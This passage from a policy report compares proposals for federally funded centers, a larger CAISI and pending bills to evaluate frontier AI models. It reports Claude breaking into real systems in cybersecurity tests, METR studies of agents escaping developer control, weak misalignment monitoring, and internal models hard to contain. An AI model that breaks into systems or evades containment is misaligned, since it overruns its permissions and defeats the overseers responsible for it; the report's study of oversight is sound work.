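| Training data and internal records | How a behavior arose, how often it occurs in daily work and whether the company's monitoring catches it | Anything the company did not record or does not disclose |

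Having the weights also lets government testers run the model on their own secure computers and ask it classified questions. The levels of access do not always build on one another, however. An auditor may read a company's internal records without getting a copy of the weights, while anyone can download an open-weight model but will usually learn little about its training data.

Anthropic's investigation of its own hacking incidents shows how much the records can matter. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed some. The missed transcripts contained a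 fourth case, from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The company found its mistake because it was preparing to show an outsider its records. But it relied on its own model to review the transcripts, which is a weakness if the model shares the blind spots under investigation. Only someone with access to the transcripts could repeat the search with a different tool.

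### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had this kind of access at several companies. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In May it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the evidence behind the report was private, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how staff used the models.

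In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of the next risk report, misalignment meaning that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They did not think the evidence came close to ruling out misalignment. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, because of examples the company had left out of the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted none of it.

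The November assessment went much deeper. Six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

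METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended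 on it. The FFRDC rules do not give a center even this much protection from its sponsor.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how private evidence can change an assessment. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote in the private version that the speed-up was plausibly already above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is almost 2, but a reader of the public version would probably have guessed that the company was further from doubling its speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning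 threshold.

Neither review shows what the companies' newest systems are like. One of the models covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), "Model 2", was unreleased but only slightly more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported in late November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A public laboratory limited to released models would study systems the developers had already surpassed. It would also miss any models a company kept for its own use, an option that staff at both companies were debating.

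### What a laboratory could do without its own frontier model

An organization can test a model without having trained it. The British institute, METR and the government's nuclear weapons experts have produced useful results on models that others built. Such testing works well for measuring dangerous knowledge, hacking ability and the strength of safeguards, because a tester can judge these by what the model does. It can also reveal misbehavior, as the Mythos 5 test did.

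Testing helps much less in finding out why training produces unwanted goals. For that, researchers need to train models repeatedly, changing one thing at a time, and compare the results. They can do this cheaply with small models, but the findings may not hold for much larger ones.

Open-weight models fill part of this gap. The best of them trail the strongest public models by only months, so a laboratory could train an unwanted goal into one and see whether colleagues can detect the goal. It could also study the model's internal workings and test new ways to make it safer. The laboratory could do this without a company's permission, and other researchers could download the same model to check the results. Using open-weight models may be the most practical way for a new public center to do basic research on detection and control.

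The lag matters more when progress speeds up. If capabilities are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is METR's central estimate from Anthropic's benchmark data, a six-month lag is equivalent to about eleven months at the earlier pace. The lag behind the companies' internal models is even greater. Work on an open model also cannot establish that a particular company's next model is safe, because the two are trained differently.

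The remaining option is to compel access by law. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models, including their source code, and fine developers that refuse. The United States has no comparable federal law, although some pending bills would create one. Such a law could cover the work that depends most on developers' cooperation, including tests before release, inspection of internal models and audits of company records.

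Access would not give government bodies good methods for assessing risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She worries that people are planning audits before the science exists to support them, and wants companies to make their evidence public so that many researchers can debate what it means. An official inspector who had full access but kept the findings secret would not solve this problem. Some evidence must stay secret, such as details that would help people build weapons, but her argument is strong for evidence about how models behave and how well companies monitor them.

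The money needed is modest. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it at all six companies that signed the accord would take a little over three person-years, which even CAISI could fund. Each assessment would cover only one question at one point in time, and new models appear every few months, but even a budget many times larger would be small compared with Lincoln Laboratory's. Skilled people and permission to enter the companies are harder to get. A law could grant that permission and take the final decision on redactions away from the company under review.

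## 2023–2026: proposals to house AI safety research in such a center

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by the economist Samuel Hammond, was an early call for a large government program. It would have compelled the leading AI companies to work together under officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency. Companies could have continued low-risk research freely, but for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would have had to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. They could have done the largest training runs only in secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks.

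He also wanted the government to spend several billion dollars on models too powerful for companies to build at a profit, so that researchers could study dangerous behavior years in advance. He used an estimate that GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million to train. Companies have since built far more capable models at their own expense, so the government would now have to spend heavily just to catch up.

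The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president, made a proposal closer to an FFRDC that October. Its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) called for a rapid response team that would catalog AI incidents, test models and recommend fixes. The Commerce Department would lead a group of sponsoring agencies, and the team would draw on existing FFRDCs. Companies might have to share trade secrets with the team, and the committee thought an FFRDC could be a trusted place to do so.

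The committee's precedent was the first computer emergency response team, which the Pentagon's research agency placed in the newly founded Software Engineering Institute in the 1980s. The team had basic capabilities within several months. The Federation of American Scientists has since published two more detailed plans, one for a new center and one that relies on existing centers.

### A new laboratory under the Commerce Department

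The National AI Laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would develop ways to measure and predict how AI models behave. It would use these methods to help write international standards, find security weaknesses and advise on export controls. It would also research interpretability (how models work internally) and how to keep models under control, which are among the areas that existing centers have neglected.

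The Federation describes two possible versions, a small prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The laboratory would be comparable to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Researchers at either would experiment on models that others had trained and build much smaller ones of their own, but would not train frontier models. Their work would still require millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

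To set up the laboratory, the Commerce Department would have to follow the regulation's steps for creating an FFRDC, choose an operator and sign a sponsoring agreement. Congress's yearly ban on new Defense Department centers would not apply. Commerce might not need a new law, but it would need money, and the Federation accepts that steady funding may depend on the congressional appropriations committees.

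### Existing defense centers as assessors

Mingyan (Iris) Liu wrote the second plan, which the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026. It would change how the government carries out Executive Order 14409, the June order on testing models' hacking ability. Liu objects that the National Security Agency both helps set the order's threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake such as delaying a harmless model or missing a dangerous one.

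Liu would therefore have four centers do the testing: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The full text, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), describes the process:

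1. The agencies named in the order write the classified tests, as they do now.
2. When a developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department gives one of the centers a task order, and the developer gives that center access to the model.
3. The center runs the tests on an isolated, secure system and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report stating, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, falls below it or remains undetermined.
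5. The NSA's director uses the report to make the final decision.

Liu modeled this on FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud computing services. Accredited assessors test a service's security, and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

The Defense Department could order the tests under its existing sponsoring agreements, which makes the legal route simple. The ban does not block the plan because it creates no new center. The ban would matter only if the work became too large for the four centers and the department wanted to create a dedicated one.

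Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, or starting with a smaller one-year pilot. The work would take an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years annually, with 20 to 30 for testing, 12 to 18 for secure computing and 6 to 10 for reports. The total is less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the defense centers.

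With that many testers, the centers would carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each taking roughly one staff-year. But the government gets a model for at most 30 days, so a center would need about 12 people working full time to finish an evaluation in that time. The four centers together could handle about two models at once. That roughly matches the average workload, but they couldn't keep up if several companies released models in the same month.

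### Pay

Most federal employees can earn no more than a limit of just under $200,000. According to the Federation, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice that limit, or about $400,000, and senior researchers five times the limit or more, which is about $1 million at minimum.

An FFRDC can pay above the civil service limit if its budget allows. The Software Engineering Institute's $130 million budget comes to about $186,000 per employee, which has to cover buildings, computers and benefits as well as salaries. A laboratory with the same budget and staff could not come close to matching what AI companies pay. A small center with $30 million and 60 employees might do better, since it would have $500,000 per employee, although computing would use up some of that.

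The Federation expects interesting work to make up for some of the difference in pay. It points out that many top industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower salaries because they wanted more freedom. But the laboratory would be competing with universities, where researchers can usually publish what they find. The FFRDC rules do not guarantee that right, so a researcher giving up a high salary for the freedom to publish would be wise to ask for it in the sponsoring agreement. Liu's plan would appeal less to such researchers because it involves classified tests and reports.

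Shares in AI companies, which the Federation mentions as an obstacle to government employment, would also be a problem at an FFRDC. Someone leaving a frontier developer could own far more than the $15,000 limit for a waiver at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The center could keep such people from working on their former employer's models, but it would then lose their help with the models they knew best.

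### Start-up time

The most recent example at the Commerce Department is the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE runs. The department published its first notice on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later, on 24 September 2014. At the same pace, a notice in January 2027 would lead to a contract in June 2028. Commerce would need to define the mission and find the money before publishing the notice, and the operator would still have to hire researchers and obtain computers after winning the contract. The Federation wants the laboratory in place within two years, which looks possible only if Commerce starts almost immediately.

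A lot can change in 17 months. If an agency had published a notice in July 2025, it would only now be choosing an operator, and it would have written the center's mission nine months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release the company restricted because of its hacking ability.

Congress could cut up to about three months of notice by ordering the department to create the center. Choosing an operator without a competition might save more time, but the department would lose the chance to compare several organizations, none of which has run such a laboratory.

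Liu's plan is much faster because the centers already exist, and the emergency response team of the 1980s is a good precedent for it. But that team could begin with reports from people whose computers had been attacked. The assessors would need unreleased models from developers, so the centers might be ready in months but have nothing to test.

### Independence from companies and the sponsor

Both plans would keep developers from funding the people who evaluate their models, whereas under the December agreement six AI companies will hire their own auditors. Developers would still have some influence because their participation is voluntary, and a company that disliked a center's report could withhold its next model from the center.

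A bigger weakness of the National AI Laboratory is its lack of independence from its sponsor. Commerce would decide what the laboratory worked on and whether to renew its agreement. The Federation presents the laboratory as a way to promote exports of American AI and support the administration's trade policy, but it would also look for dangerous flaws in American models, and developers could lose foreign customers if it found a serious one. The Federation probably had good political reasons to stress exports, but a laboratory meant mainly for safety would be better off without the task of promoting them.

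Liu's plan would leave the NSA and its parent, the Defense Department, in charge. Liu admits that the centers are not perfectly insulated, but argues that the people writing the evaluation would at least work outside the office making the decision. This would be an improvement, because a director who wanted to ignore a center's findings would have to overrule a written report. The improvement would be smallest at the Institute for Defense Analyses' center, because the NSA sponsors it.

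The Defense Department also has disputes with developers. If, during its dispute with Anthropic, a defense center had reported that one of the company's models crossed the threshold, the company and its supporters would have had reason to wonder whether the department had influenced the result, even if the testing was sound.

### Secrecy

The National AI Laboratory could do most of its work in the open, so other scientists could check its methods and use them on their own models. The Federation expects that some staff would need security clearances, for example to check whether a model could reveal secret information, but that much of the research would not involve classified material.

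Liu complains that developers cannot see what the government is testing or check that it treats every company alike, and fears that this will discourage them from taking part. Liu's plan would not let them see the tests either, because both the tests and the reports would be classified. Developers would have to trust Lincoln Laboratory or MITRE instead of the NSA, which some may prefer. The centers could write the unclassified summaries that Hickok wanted, which would do more for public confidence.

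### Expertise in the government

The Federation relies on CAISI for the expertise the government needs to judge the National AI Laboratory's work. It also argues that the Commerce Department cannot recruit the AI experts it needs. The two claims are compatible because judging research takes fewer people than doing it. But CAISI has no permanent director, and the full laboratory would have 13 times CAISI's budget.

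The defense plan has an advantage here because the NSA knows a great deal about hacking. It is much less clear that its officials could judge research on models' unintended goals, but the plan does not require them to. Liu dismisses GAO's criticisms of how agencies manage FFRDCs as concerns about governance and cost that do not significantly affect the quality of the work. This is too optimistic, because when sponsors cannot measure how well a center performs, as GAO found at several defense centers, they may not notice if the quality falls.

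It is also unclear who in the government is responsible for evaluating AI models and deciding on their release. In August 2026 several senators asked the administration which agencies and officials do this and whether independent experts can take part. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) lists seven bodies that might have a role, from CAISI to the National Security Council. A new center would need one sponsor that could settle disagreements among these bodies.

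### A larger CAISI

The main alternatives differ from an FFRDC in who would do the testing and how the testers would get access to models.

| Option | Who would test | Access to models | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | A contractor's staff | By agreement with developers | About 17 months to choose an operator |
| Existing defense FFRDCs | Staff at four centers | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Possibly months |
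| Larger CAISI | Civil servants | Voluntary unless Congress adds powers | More than 18 months for full capacity |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Required by law | Most measures 18 months after the bill becomes law |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR bills | Licensed private organizations | Required by law | At least 180 days for FRONTIER's rules in the July version |
| Single government project | The project's own staff | The project would build the models | Unknown |

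The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff, a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million and $155 million to $275 million in startup funding. The center would test models, research alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and warn the president directly about severe threats.

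Much of the start-up money would pay for a computing facility secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Some tests require a copy of a model's weights, and anyone who stole the copy could use the model without safeguards. The facility could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but construction would begin only 12 to 18 months into the program. The budget for the National AI Laboratory includes no comparable facility. To hold frontier weights, the laboratory would have to build one or borrow space at an Energy Department laboratory, so the proposed budget is probably too low for that work.

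The two plans also assume very different staff costs. The larger CAISI would spend between $840,000 and just over $1 million a year per technical employee, including computing and other expenses. At that rate, the $130 million for the full National AI Laboratory would support only about 125 to 155 technical staff. The comparison is rough, because the 700 people at the Software Engineering Institute include all kinds of employees, but it suggests that a frontier AI laboratory with the same budget would have far fewer staff than the institute.

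A larger CAISI would not need to find an operator and would keep expertise inside the government. The Federation hopes special hiring rules and bonuses would help with pay, but they are unlikely to close a fivefold gap. Direct political control is the more serious disadvantage, though an FFRDC would be only slightly better protected from it. The Federation's plan includes a GAO review after three years and a National Academies study of the center's scientific quality, both of which would also be useful for an FFRDC.

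The two options can work together. In its proposal for the National AI Laboratory, the Federation suggests that a stronger CAISI could coordinate standards and oversee the laboratory. This would help answer the objection about expertise, but Congress would have to fund both.

### Government evaluators inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the bill a floor that states could exceed. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

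The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that models would have to meet government standards and that the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities and require the company to keep people meaningfully involved in research.

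Neither FFRDC plan would give testers this kind of access. Evaluators at a company's offices could see its strongest internal models without relying on its goodwill. But the government would have to recruit those evaluators under the same pay limits CAISI faces now. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's assumptions, so the government would need to rotate them or have someone else check their work.

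Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would start in about July 2028, around the time a new Commerce FFRDC would have an operator. The bill could solve the center's access problem, and the center could supply specialists to support the evaluators. Under the Bell Report's principle, government officials would still have to make the decisions.

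### Independent verification organizations

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent organizations for most of the testing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license the verifiers and have 180 days to write the main rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Targeted News Service reports that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His bill would go further and require government approval before a company could release an advanced model.

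The case for private verifiers is that the expertise is already outside the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill would use specialists' knowledge and capacity while the Commerce Department set licensing criteria. Several organizations could also compete to develop better methods, whereas a single center would have less reason to improve once its sponsor routinely renewed its agreement.

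Verifiers that depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors sometimes do. The July version of FRONTIER would have GAO report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. An FFRDC does not have this conflict of interest, but the ban on competing with private companies would make it hard for a center to become a licensed verifier. It could instead develop methods for verifiers or help the government check their results.

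The government would also need experts to decide which verifiers to license. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the July version for doing too little to set up the office that would do this. An FFRDC could give that office technical support, but an office with hardly any experts of its own would struggle to direct the center.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory audits and binding safety standards written by the government, which they called the minimum they would expect. FRONTIER falls short of that minimum because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The coalition has a good argument, since an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules may approve a company whose rules are weak. FRONTIER partly addresses this by having licensed verifiers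 judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate.

Hashim and colleagues regard MONITOR's licensing as a formal version of what the administration already does. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions since April amount to licensing, even though Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorize any mandatory system. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

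### A single government project

The most drastic alternative is for the government to take control of frontier AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without arguing for or against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. The government might try to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense. It could in effect stop companies from training frontier models outside the project by controlling the supply of computing power, though whether the law permits this is disputed.

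A government project would have the models, data and records that an outside laboratory lacks, so it could study how unwanted goals arise. But the same organization would both build the models and judge their safety, and if its leaders thought they were racing another country, they would have a strong reason to accept weak evidence of safety. An outside center can at least report that a model is dangerous without having to delay its own program.

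Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several protections against this. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could block the project from training a new model. Risks would be estimated at every stage by a team separate from the one managing them, and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could object anonymously through a formal channel, with someone else representing them.

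These protections are more specific than anything in the FFRDC rules. A board with power over training would make sense only for an organization that builds frontier models, but the channel for dissent would be useful at any laboratory. The Commerce or Defense Department could require such a channel in a sponsoring agreement without taking over an AI company.
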